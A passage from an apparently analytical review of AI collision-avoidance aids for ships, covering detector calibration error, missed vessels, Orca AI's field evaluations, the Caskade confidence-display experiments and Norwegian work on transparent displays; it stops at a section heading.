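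An officer who sees a score of 0.9 will naturally read it as a nine-in-ten chance that the detection is a real vessel. Suppose a tester collects 100 detections that scored 0.9 and finds that 75 are real vessels. The score implied 90, so the system is overconfident by 15 percentage points at that score.

Expected calibration error summarises such gaps in one figure. The tester sorts the detections into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin, the tester compares the average score with the share of detections that were right, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more detections. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, give the formula as:

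ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of detections in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of detections in that bin, and N is the total number of detections. For each bin, acc(Bₘ) is the share of detections that were right and conf(Bₘ) is their average score. If the 100 detections in the example were the only ones, the error would be 0.15.

The expected calibration error can hide errors in the scores that the officer sees, because it also averages in faint boxes that never reach the screen. Suppose the same system also produced 900 faint boxes with a score of 0.02, of which 18, or 2 per cent, were real, so that their scores were exactly right. The expected calibration error would then be 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.015, and the system would look almost perfectly calibrated. The scores on the officer's screen would still be 15 points too high.

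Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, point out that a developer can get a very low calibration error by discarding nearly all detections, because the measure ignores missed objects. They note that researchers often calculate it only for detections above some confidence threshold, commonly 0.3. A manufacturer that quotes a calibration error should therefore also state which detections it counted.

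Good calibration does not guarantee good detection either, because a detector's scores can be accurate for the objects it finds while it misses many others. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime road pictures and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three of them, from the YOLO family, kept their calibration error below 0.03 in every condition, but their average precision was 53 to 58 per cent lower at night than on clear days. The smallest of the three found 70 per cent of cars by day and 52 per cent at night.

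DETR, a detector with a different design, had a calibration error of 0.44 even in clear weather, and 0.58 at night. How far a user can trust a score therefore depends on the detector as well as the weather. Two camera systems on the same bridge could show the same score for the same boat, even though one system's scores are much less reliable than the other's.

### Correcting the scores

Developers can correct scores without retraining the network, and *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) describes two common ways. In histogram binning, the developer tests the system on labelled pictures and replaces the scores in each bin with the share of its detections that were correct. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.75.

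The other method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output z by a constant T before converting it into a score. For a yes-or-no output, the score is 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers a score of 0.9 (a z of about 2.2) to 0.75 and a score of 0.6 to 0.55. The developer chooses the T that best fits the labelled pictures. The boxes keep the same order by score, and the system still misses any vessel it missed before.

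Both corrections depend on the pictures that the developer used. Suppose those pictures show clear weather and the ship enters fog, where only 50 of every 100 boxes with a raw score of 0.9 are real. The screen still shows 0.75, which is 25 points too high. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors cope with new conditions, reports that calibration often fails when conditions change. The scores may become too high or too low, and the error may vary with the type of object, its size or its place in the picture. Low sun on one side of the ship could make the scores wrong on that side only.

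Correcting the scores again would require labelled pictures from the new conditions, which nobody on the bridge has. Even a careful correction can fail when conditions change. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to turn a detector's outputs into probabilities. On new road pictures from the same collection, its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. In fog pictures from another collection, 17 per cent of the boxes that it rated at about 9 per cent were real. Because those probabilities were too low, a rule such as "in fog, believe the score less" would not fix the problem. Whether people make good use of even an accurate displayed percentage is a separate question for experiments.

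### The vessels that have no score

The system found 180 of the 200 vessels in the example. It produced no box, score or warning for the other 20. Taylor and colleagues write that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". Recalibration cannot help with these vessels because they have no score to correct.

The value of an empty screen as evidence of an empty sea therefore depends on the system's recall in the present conditions. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a small boat lies in a certain direction. If the system detects 90 per cent of such boats and shows nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. If glare prevents the camera from detecting anything in that direction, the screen looks the same, but the chance is still 5 per cent.

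A camera takes many pictures of the same boat, but the extra pictures help less than they would if misses were independent, because the causes of a miss tend to last. The sun stays low for an hour, and a hull of an unfamiliar shape is just as unfamiliar in the next picture. If misses were independent, a system with a 10 per cent chance of missing the boat in each picture would miss it in three pictures running only once in a thousand times.

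Researchers can at least count the objects a detector misses in tests. Park and colleagues propose an "object-level" calibration error, which is calculated from the list of real objects instead of the list of detections, so every missed object makes the result worse. This would improve the figures manufacturers give buyers. But it cannot be used to warn an officer during a watch, because calculating it requires a list of everything that was really there.

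Another approach estimates the probability that a given part of the picture is empty. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) train a network to estimate the expected number of objects in any area of the picture, including areas where it draws no box. If Λ is the expected number of objects in an area, the probability that the area is empty is e^(−Λ). An area with 0.05 expected objects has a 95 per cent probability of being empty, and one with 0.5 has a 61 per cent probability. A ship's display could use these probabilities to shade the part of the horizon where it is uncertain whether an object is present.

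To test the method, the researchers placed 50 random rectangles on each street picture. They checked the predicted probability that no object overlapped each rectangle against what was actually there. For rectangles of 1,000 pixels, the calibration error was between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the network. For two well-known ordinary detectors, it was 0.99, almost the worst possible.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because ordinary detectors are not designed to estimate whether an area is clear. The researchers had to derive a probability from the detectors' internal scores as if each part of the picture were independent of its neighbours. If 1,000 pixels each have a 99 per cent chance of being background, multiplying those chances gives a probability of 0.004 per cent that the whole area is empty, which is far too low. Still, the result supports the point that an ordinary detector contains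 no usable estimate of whether an area is clear.

The new method's average precision for people and vehicles was lower than that of the ordinary detectors, at between 49 and 55 against 57 and 59. The researchers also tested it on pictures from drones and from small indoor and garden robots, but not at sea, where waves, haze and a distant horizon would make it harder to judge whether an area is empty. The method deals with ambiguous pictures, but recognising that a picture is unlike anything in the training data requires other techniques.

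### What Orca AI's system shows the officer

Orca AI sells one of the camera systems in commercial use. Its chief technology officer, Dor Raviv, says more than 1,200 vessels use it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*. The main equipment is the SeaPod, a fixed unit on top of the bridge with daylight and thermal cameras that cover up to 360 degrees. The company describes it as a digital watchkeeper that identifies and classifies objects and estimates their distance in real time. It is meant to detect close objects and those that conventional equipment shows poorly, and the results appear on a display in the bridge console.

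The two kinds of camera complement each other. A thermal camera detects the heat that objects give off, so it works in the dark. Liu and colleagues say thermal cameras are usable in almost all weather, although heavy rain and hot backgrounds can interfere with them. They also say a typical thermal picture is only 640 pixels wide. If it covered a 60-degree field of view, a 10-metre boat a mile away would be about 3 pixels long.

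Computer Weekly's description omits the figures an officer would need to judge how far to rely on the system. It gives no distance at which the SeaPod detects a boat of a given size, no limits for rain, fog or glare, and no rate of missed vessels or false alarms. It also does not mention a confidence score on the display. MarineLink's *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of of AI* (2026) and The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* report on the system's benefits without giving any of these limits.

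The company's manuals for crews may contain such figures. If they do not, the officer is told the system's purpose but not its capability or limitations. As a useful counterpart to a radar's stated ranges, the manufacturer could give the share of 10-metre boats that the system detects at one and two miles by day, at night and in moderate rain, with the number of false alarms per hour in each case. It would also need to state where it collected the test pictures, since Liang and colleagues found a large drop in performance on pictures from elsewhere.

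### One voyage with Lloyd's Register

Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, assessed the system in 2026. Its assessor, Han Beng Koe, joined a feeder ship, which carries containers between large and small ports. The ship sailed 828 nautical miles from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta via Bar in Montenegro. The route included open water, congested port approaches, the Strait of Messina and the anchorage at Marsaxlokk.

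Koe compared the system with "established navigation references" and gave feedback on its performance and usability. Lloyd's Register also held workshops on how well the system supports its users. This work produced a framework for evaluating such systems, based on precision, recall and crew feedback. These are the right things to measure, but Computer Weekly reports no values for precision or recall. Koe's published comment, that the trial gives "a clear indication of the performance potential" of the technology, contains no measurement an officer could use.

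A single voyage could not have established how often the system misses vessels. At 15 knots, 828 miles takes a little over two days. Even if the ship had met 100 vessels in that time and the system had detected every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Splitting the results into small boats, night and rain would leave only a few cases in each group.

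Measuring recall at sea also requires a reliable list of the vessels that were present. A list drawn from radar and AIS will leave out some of the small boats that the cameras are meant to detect. Assessors using that list might count a boat that only the camera detects as a false alarm, and they would not count a boat that every system misses. An extra lookout with binoculars could fill some of the gaps by day, but fewer at night. It would be better for the assessors to send out a small boat that records its own position, so that they know when the system should have detected it.

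### The NorthStandard study

Orca AI's second piece of field evidence covers far more sailing. MarineLink reports that the company and NorthStandard, a mutual insurer that covers shipowners' liabilities, studied 139 vessels over more than 10.8 million nautical miles. They counted high-severity close encounters, defined by the closest point of approach, the time remaining until it, the COLREGs situation and traffic density. These encounters fell by 22 per cent within the first six months and by 52 per cent over 12 months.

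The study's size is a strength. Collisions on 139 ships in a year would be too rare to reveal a trend, but close encounters are common enough. Measured distances and times are also less subjective than officers' reports of whether they feel safer. But the comparison does not show that the system caused the fall in close encounters.

The main problem is that the study compares months 10 to 12 after installation with the first three months, so the ships had the system in both periods. The figure of 52 per cent therefore doesn't measure the difference between sailing with and without the system. It exaggerates the benefit if the new equipment distracted crews at first and made the early months unusually bad. It also leaves out any benefit the system provided from the first day.

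The weather, the fishing fleets and perhaps a ship's route also change during the year, and a ship that received the system in January would have its winter months compared with October to December. Staggered installation dates would even out some of these differences, but a control group of similar ships without the system would account for them better, and MarineLink mentions none. Suppose close encounters fell from 100 to 48 on the equipped ships and from 100 to 60 on comparable ships without the system. Only the difference between 60 and 48 could then be attributed to the system, a reduction of 20 per cent instead of 52.

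Encounters fell by 36 per cent in the North and Baltic Seas and by 18 per cent in the China Sea and the Sea of Japan, both well below the overall fall of 52 per cent. Either encounters fell by much more than half elsewhere, or the ships spent less of the later period in busy waters. In the second case, a change of routes would account for part of the overall improvement.

Shore managers may also have contributed. The Maritime Executive describes how Torsten Pedersen expanded the use of Orca AI at the shipowner Seaspan from limited trials to 100 ships. His team used the system's data to analyse manoeuvres on arrival and departure, gave captains feedback and recognised those who did exceptionally well. The article reports immediate safety improvements. If managers of the ships in the NorthStandard study did the same, encounters could have fallen because captains knew somebody was reviewing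 their passing distances, even if officers rarely looked at the display. That would be a benefit of the product, but it would not show how well the cameras inform the officer on watch.

Orca AI is also a co-author with a commercial interest in the result. This does not make the figures wrong, and an insurer that pays for collisions has good reason to want accurate ones. But somebody had to decide which encounters counted as high-severity and which months to compare. A more convincing study would fix those choices in advance, install the system on randomly chosen ships first, and compare them with the ships still waiting for it over the same months.

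Neither Computer Weekly nor MarineLink reports any measurement of over-reliance. Lloyd's Register collected the crew's views on usability, but an officer can find a display easy to use and still stop verifying what it shows. MarineLink reports that crews "relied more heavily on the system" in the most complex waters and presents this as a success. Records of use cannot show whether an officer compares the camera with the radar and the view outside or relies on the camera alone.

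Suppose an officer notices 90 per cent of small boats unaided and the camera also detects 90 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss one boat in 100. If the officer stops looking because the camera is usually right, they miss ten in 100, as many as the officer did without the camera. The total number of close encounters might still fall, because most involve larger ships that the camera detects well. The *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system had also worked well for years before the grounding, and a study of safety outcomes from those years would probably have found nothing wrong.

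To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases where the aid is wrong and a record of what the officer did next. Such cases are rare at sea, and often nobody notices them. In an experiment, researchers can decide when the aid will be wrong.

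## The Caskade experiments: does a confidence percentage help?

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, programmed a simulated manoeuvre adviser, Caskade, to recommend the worse turn on certain trials and recorded whether psychology students followed its advice. In one experiment, they told the students beforehand what Caskade took into account. In the other, half the students saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation displayed beside it as a percentage. The percentage made no measurable difference to what the students did.

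Caskade does not use machine learning. The researchers decided in advance when it would be wrong and how confident it would appear, which nobody can do with a real camera system. The results are still relevant to machine-learning aids, because an officer who sees "70%" beside a recommendation has to interpret that number whatever kind of program produced it.

### Eight seconds to choose a turn

The students took part online, on their own computers, for about 45 minutes. The screen showed two ships from above, the student's own and another that was overtaking, crossing or meeting it. After 16 seconds, Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or staying on course. The student then had 8 seconds to pause the scene and choose to turn 15 or 30 degrees to either side or stay on course. Students could not change speed or change course again. The scene ran for another 6 seconds, and the student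 received a score for passing distance, efficiency and following the rules. Each student completed 40 trials, of which 32 required a turn.

The researchers had taught the students a simplified version of the COLREGs, in which the ship that gives way should pass behind the other, usually by turning right. Caskade gave each direction three penalties between 0 and 1, for passing close to the other ship, for straying from the original course and for breaking the rules. It added them with equal weight and recommended the direction with the lower total. For example, a right turn with penalties of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 has a total of 1.0. A left turn with penalties of 0.2, 0.1 and 1 has a total of 1.3, so Caskade would recommend turning right even though the left turn leaves more room. It recommended a left turn only when the advantages in distance and efficiency outweighed the penalty for breaking the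 rules.

### Telling people beforehand what the adviser considers

Experiment 1 had 72 participants, and Caskade recommended the better turn on 28 of the 32 trials (87.5 per cent). The researchers told the students that Caskade was reliable but not perfect, without giving the figure, and that it took the COLREGs into account. This gave the students a reason to accept a left turn, because Caskade had already weighed the rule against the other factors.

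When the advice was correct, students followed 82 per cent of recommendations to turn right and 61 per cent of those to turn left. The ships passed an average of 60.7 pixels apart on the screen when students followed the advice and 32.1 when they did not. Almost all of this difference came from rejected right turns, which reduced the distance from 63.2 pixels to 24.3. Rejected left turns reduced it only from 50.9 to 42.7. The students chose which advice to reject, so the differences may not be due to the rejections alone, but their reluctance to cross ahead of another ship seems to have reduced the passing distance only slightly.

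The students were much worse at spotting bad advice. They followed Caskade 68 per cent of the time on the four trials where it was wrong, against 72 per cent when it was right. Assuming that everyone who rejected a turn took the opposite one, the average student chose the better direction on about 21 of the 32 trials. A student who always followed Caskade would have done so on 28.

A student who always follows advice that is 87.5 per cent reliable chooses the better of two turns 87.5 per cent of the time. A student who cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows a random 87.5 per cent of it, does so only 78 per cent of the time (0.875² + 0.125²). Matching compliance to reliability is therefore the wrong target, although Pharmer and colleagues regard the gap between 72 per cent compliance and 87.5 per cent reliability as the problem to solve. Rejecting advice helps only if people reject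 wrong advice more often than right advice, and here the difference was 4 percentage points.

To find out whether the instructions had helped, the researchers compared their results with those that Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) reported in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*. The 2025 paper is inconsistent about the earlier study's results. Its introduction gives compliance as 71 per cent overall and 63 per cent for left turns, but its account of Experiment 1 gives 66 and 48 per cent. The new figure of 61 per cent for left turns is a large improvement on 48 per cent but no improvement on 63 per cent.

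The discrepancy may arise because the two sets of figures describe different versions of the adviser. In one of the 2020 study's two experiments, the adviser considered only safety, and in the other it also considered efficiency and the COLREGs. An adviser that took account of the rules was therefore not new in 2025, although the later paper implies that it was.

Even if 48 per cent is the right baseline, the instructions may not have caused the increase. The researchers had also changed the algorithm and the scoring, and they tested different students. The paper first reports an improvement in safety over 2020 and later reports no improvement. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the researchers would have had to give the same adviser to two randomly assigned groups and explain it to only one.

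*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that kind of comparison for a different aid, which marked possible mines in images. Only one group knew how many false alarms to expect, and it did not detect mines significantly better than the other. This briefing described how often the aid errs, while the one in the other experiment described how the aid reasons, but neither experiment gives a manufacturer good reason to rely on a briefing alone.

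### Adding a confidence percentage

For Experiment 2, the researchers recruited 56 students and made Caskade less reliable, so that it was right on 24 of the 32 turns. They had already published the experiment's main result in *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022), so the 2025 version is a fuller analysis of the same experiment.

Students who saw the confidence percentage followed 75.3 per cent of the advice, compared with 72.2 per cent for those who did not see it. Passing distances were almost the same in the two groups. Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.2 with the percentage and 8.1 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. In a Bayesian test, the data on how often students followed the advice were about three times as likely if the percentage had no effect as if it had one, which is modest evidence for no effect.

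The evidence is weaker for wrong advice, which matters most for over-reliance. Students shown the percentage followed wrong advice 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for those not shown it. Given the standard errors, the true rate with the percentage could be anywhere from 8 points lower to 26 points higher than the rate without it. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a harmful effect, with a reassuring percentage making people more willing to accept a bad turn.

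When Caskade's advice was correct, students who were shown the confidence percentage followed the advice 76.2 per cent of the time, and those who weren't followed it 74.5 per cent of the time. Assuming that students who rejected one turn would have taken the other, those shown the percentage chose the better turn on about 21.4 of the 32 trials, and the rest did so on about 21.8. Both groups would have done better by always following Caskade's advice, which was correct on 24 trials.

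On the wrong-advice trials, students who followed the advice passed the other ship at 56 to 58 pixels on average, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. If these figures are correct, the advice was wrong by the researchers' combined standard, but following it kept the ships farther apart. In that case, rejecting the advice made the encounter more dangerous, so a percentage that helped students recognise wrong advice could not have increased their safety margins.

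### How the displayed numbers hid the differences

The researchers gave Caskade lower confidence percentages on hard trials, in which turning left or right would leave nearly the same distance between the ships. They also made Caskade wrong more often on these trials, because a real adviser with noisy sensors would also make more mistakes on them. The compliance figures in the table combine students who saw the percentage with those who did not.

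| Trials | Confidence shown | Advice right | Share right | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 58% | 64.3% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% | 73.4% |
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 100% | 80.6% |

Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the advice is right, was good only in the middle row. Measured from the midpoint of each range, the displayed confidence was about 9 points too high on hard trials and 22 points too low on easy ones. The average error, weighted by the number of trials, was about 10 points. These errors are not visible in the overall averages, because the mean displayed confidence was 72 per cent and Caskade was right 75 per cent of the time.

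The display also showed a 42-point difference in reliability, between 58 and 100 per cent, as a difference of about 10 points. A student who saw 67 per cent on one trial and 77 on another would reasonably have treated both as "fairly sure", although the advice was little better than a coin toss at the lower number and always right at the higher one. Pharmer and colleagues describe the percentage as a valid measure, and it did rise and fall with reliability, but the students had no way of knowing how large a difference in reliability a few points represented.

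The students may also have had little need of the percentage. Across both groups, they followed less advice on average on the harder trials. The researchers had expected students to rely on Caskade more when they found the problem difficult. They infer that students noticed more errors on hard trials and trusted Caskade less. But they measured trust only once, at the end of the session, so they cannot show that it fell on particular trials. A simpler explanation is that the students also used their own judgement, which disagreed with Caskade more often when the two turns looked alike. In either case, students could already get some of the information in the percentage from the ships' tracks and the feedback.

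### When confidence information improves decisions

Even a perfectly calibrated display could have helped these students only a little. A person should follow the adviser when it is more likely to be right than they are. If h is the person's own chance of choosing correctly, and the adviser is right a share a of the time in a band containing n of the N trials, the best achievable accuracy is

Σ (n/N) × max(a, h)

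Someone who always follows Caskade is right on 24 of 32 trials. Someone with an unaided accuracy of 65 per cent should follow it on the 20 easy and medium trials, where it is right 17 times, and decide alone on the 12 hard ones. If their accuracy is still 65 per cent on the hard trials, they can expect 17 + 12 × 0.65 = 24.8 correct choices, a gain of less than one. If it is 58 per cent or lower, they gain nothing. An expert who chose correctly on 9 of the 12 hard trials would gain two correct choices.

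Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed a continuous version of this calculation and tested its main prediction. They asked 110 people to judge which of four colours had the most dots in a moving picture. Each participant answered, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise. Four of the assistants were right 66 per cent of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

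Participants' final accuracy was 67, 69, 73 and 78 per cent when the values for how well the assistant's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones were 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, respectively. A fifth assistant was right only 55 per cent of the time, but its confidence separated right from wrong almost perfectly (0.99), and people who used it also reached 78 per cent. A less accurate assistant can therefore be more useful if its confidence score shows clearly when to ignore it.

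If all scores within a band count as equal, Caskade's value on this measure is 0.74. In the dot experiment, confidence of about that quality raised accuracy by only two points over useless confidence, an effect that a study of 56 people would probably be too small to detect. Recalibrating the display to show 58, 73 and 100 per cent would make the differences easier to notice but would not change the value, because the order of the scores would stay the same.

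Other experiments suggest that people respond when the differences are easier to see. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model's confidence ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, and the display showed it as the number of times out of ten the model was right in similar cases. When that number was above eight, people who saw it adopted the model's answer noticeably more often than people who did not.

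However, their final answers were no more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants. Low confidence correctly indicated that the model was more likely to be wrong, but the participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so their own judgment was not a better alternative.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar result. In the experiment, 131 students chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with the help of an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some of them saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. They rejected more advice when the label was "somewhat". They caught more of the aid's errors this way but also discarded more of its good advice, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

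The clearest success comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the others also saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the confidence updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

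An important difference is that the icing aid's reliability varied more widely than Caskade's. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the icing aid was right on 89 per cent of high-confidence trials but only 25 per cent of low-confidence ones. Rejecting low-confidence advice was therefore a good rule, and some pilots reported following it, although it led them to reject some advice that was correct. Caskade was right more than half the time even at its lowest confidence, so its display never gave the students a clear reason to reject its advice.

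The pilots were also experts, and they could watch the aircraft respond and change their minds, whereas the students had to commit to one turn. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each of these advantages contributed. Still, the failures and the success fit the same calculation, in which confidence information improves decisions when it identifies cases where the user has a better option than following the advice.

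The manufacturer of a manoeuvre adviser should therefore test how often the advice is right at each displayed level, not only whether the scores are correct on average. If the advice is right 95 per cent of the time at "high" and 85 per cent at "low", and officers alone would choose well 80 per cent of the time, the label should not change the decision and could do harm by leading officers to reject good advice.

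### Why trust predicts compliance poorly

In Experiment 1, the correlation between students' stated trust in Caskade and their compliance with it was 0.45, which means that trust accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in compliance (the square of the correlation). The correlations were stronger in Experiment 2, at 0.59 with the confidence percentage and 0.67 without it, but trust still accounted for less than half the variation.

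Some of the gap comes from crude measurement. The students rated their trust after the session on a questionnaire that the researchers had written for the study, and one answer cannot show how someone felt over 40 trials. But the gap also appears in other research. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automated aids and dependence on them, and found that the average correlation between the two was quite low.

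How much people rely on an aid can differ from how much they say they trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7 but followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, by contrast, people's dependence on an aid rose and fell with its reliability while their stated trust stayed the same.

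One reason is that people compare the aid with themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe the hypothesis that operators use an aid when they trust it more than their own ability, and otherwise do the task by hand. An officer who rates the adviser 8 out of 10 and their own judgement 9 would then override it, while a tired junior officer who rates the adviser 5 and their own judgement 3 would follow it. A questionnaire that measured only trust in the adviser would wrongly predict that the first officer is more likely to follow it.

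If this is right, it should help to correct people's view of their own accuracy as well as their view of the aid. The experiments in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) partly support this. When researchers brought participants' self-confidence closer to their real accuracy, participants relied on the AI more appropriately in some respects, but over-reliance did not fall significantly.

High trust can also lead people to check less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged factual claims with advice from an AI system and could consult the evidence behind it. Trust correlated with reliance on the advice at 0.425, close to the Caskade figure, and with use of the evidence at −0.29. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". On a ship, the equivalent evidence is the radar and the view from the window.

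Trust ratings may not reveal whether a confidence display works, either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the confidence attached to each prediction had little effect on people's trust. The accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy people observed mattered more. A company that surveys its crews after adding a confidence score could find trust unchanged and still not know whether officers now reject more bad advice.

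Asking whether an aid is pleasant to use may be misleading. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people worked with an AI system under five conditions. People made some of the best decisions when the advice expressed uncertainty, but the conditions with the best decisions also felt the least smooth. The wording that felt most fluent led people to approve almost everything. Lloyd's Register included crew feedback in its framework for evaluating the Orca AI system. Such feedback could count against a camera system for giving the warnings that make officers stop and look.

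### From psychology students to ships' officers

Pharmer and colleagues acknowledge that experienced navigators might use an adviser differently. Officers would probably prefer right turns more strongly than the students did, because they have trained with the rule for years and may have to answer for breaking it, whereas the students had learned it minutes earlier. In a real crossing, Rule 15 of the COLREGs requires the give-way ship to avoid crossing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. An officer who rejects an unexplained left turn may therefore be showing good judgement, but a low compliance rate would not show whether that was why the advice was rejected.

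Officers also have knowledge that the students lacked. They may have heard on the radio that the other ship is about to pick up a pilot, or know that it will soon turn for a channel. If an adviser lacks such information, its confidence could be low in the cases where the officer does better, which is necessary for confidence information to help. The result with instructor pilots is encouraging in this respect. But fog or a crowded strait can make a situation hard for both the officer and the adviser, just as the difficult census cases were hard for both people and model.

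*Digital technologies can modify the decision making process on ship bridges* tested experienced masters and inexperienced people on a simulated coastal passage in fog with several ships nearby. The inexperienced participants also found a safe route that complied with the COLREGs. This suggests that novices can provide useful evidence about simple avoidance tasks, but recognising bad advice is a different skill from finding a safe route.

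The students received a score after every trial and met four or eight errors in a session, which is far more feedback than officers get. An officer who needs advice twice a day, from an adviser that is right 99 times in 100, will meet an error about once every 50 days. The officer may not recognise it, because the ships pass safely or the officer never sees what the other turn would have done. Officers are therefore unlikely to learn from experience how often advice marked "70%" is right, and can only guess unless the manufacturer tells them.

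The largest difference is that an officer can do more with a low percentage. The students could only accept or refuse the turn, in eight seconds, with one other ship on the screen. An officer who gets an uncertain recommendation several miles from the other ship can check the radar, slow down or call the master. A low percentage can therefore be a reason to look again before deciding, a use that the Caskade task did not measure. Looking again takes effort, though. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, students were slower and reported a higher workload whenever the aid was only somewhat confident, even though they had no other ships to watch.

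## The Norwegian transparency experiments: how much should the display show?

A confidence percentage such as Caskade's gives the user a number but no reasons for it. Two overlapping groups of researchers in Norway tested a fuller display, which shows what a collision avoidance system has detected, how it interprets the traffic and what it plans to do. Researchers call this transparency. The experiments give fairly good evidence that navigators understand a system better when they can see its reasoning, but much less evidence that they notice when the reasoning is wrong.

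The systems in these experiments steer the ship themselves unless a person steps in, and that person may be in a control room ashore. An officer using a manoeuvre adviser makes a similar judgement, because in both cases a program proposes a turn and a navigator has to decide whether it is a good one. Koen van de Merwe of the classification society DNV also applies transparency to decision-support tools in a set of slides, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023). The main difference between the two kinds of system is that a supervised system makes the turn if the person does nothing, whereas an adviser's turn does not take place.

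### From navigators' tasks to layers of information

Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, starts from the work officers already do. It draws on interviews with 11 navigators and observations of navigators at work. Van de Merwe used these and the COLREGs to list the goals of collision avoidance, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision needs. The list also indicated what a supervisor would need to see once a system made the decisions.

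Such a list covers what a screen could show, but not how much of it to show at once. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, expected that showing everything would overload the supervisor, while showing a few isolated items would leave the system's reasoning unclear. They therefore sorted the information using a model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. For collision avoidance, these stages correspond to the detected objects, the picture of risk, the planned manoeuvre and its execution.

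A companion paper, *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023), describes the resulting layers as the system's perceived information, internal reasoning, decisions and planned actions. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons between manoeuvres to this scheme.

The system works through the stages in that order, but the display adds them in reverse. Van de Merwe and colleagues reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The simplest display therefore shows only the decision and planned manoeuvre, the next layer adds the analysis, and the last adds the input data. This order suits a supervisor who wants to know what will happen next, but it is less suitable for finding mistakes. A vessel the system fails to detect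 affects every later stage, and the full list of detected vessels appears only in the last layer.

### What each layer looks like

The designs use a radar screen with the ship at its centre. In the researchers' example, another ship is approaching head-on.

The first display shows the decision and the plan. A line marks the ship's intended track over three steps of six minutes each, which at 12 knots would cover 3.6 nautical miles. The letters GW mean the system intends to give way. Text on the left gives the current and next actions, including speed. The next action here is a 12-degree turn to starboard (right). An officer could question this plan from this display alone, because Rule 8 of the COLREGs requires a turn large enough for the other ship to notice readily, if circumstances allow, and 12 degrees may be too small.

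The second display adds the analysis. The ship on a collision course appears in red, and another ship that matters during the manoeuvre in orange. Labels beside them give the type of encounter, such as HO for head-on, and the type of vessel, such as MV for motor vessel. An indicator around the officer's own ship shows where it can manoeuvre in the next six minutes. Tables give more details of the other ships and the factors behind the system's choice of a safe speed.

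The third display adds the system's inputs. Every vessel the system has detected gets a green circle and an initial classification, and the tables also show sensor status.

These circles could help an officer find a vessel that the system has missed. On the second display, an unmarked radar echo might be a ship that the system classes as harmless or one that it has not detected. The third display circles the harmless ship but not the undetected one. An officer could therefore spot the missed vessel by scanning for echoes without circles, but only if the vessel appears on radar, which a small boat may not.

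Five navigators took part in workshops to develop the displays. In the final check, two of them, with an average of 12 years' experience, talked through five traffic situations. The researchers wanted to know how the navigators thought the system would solve each conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. That makes sense when testing whether a display is clear, but it leaves out how officers compare the system's solution with their own, which they have to do before accepting a turn.

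### The experiment with 34 navigators

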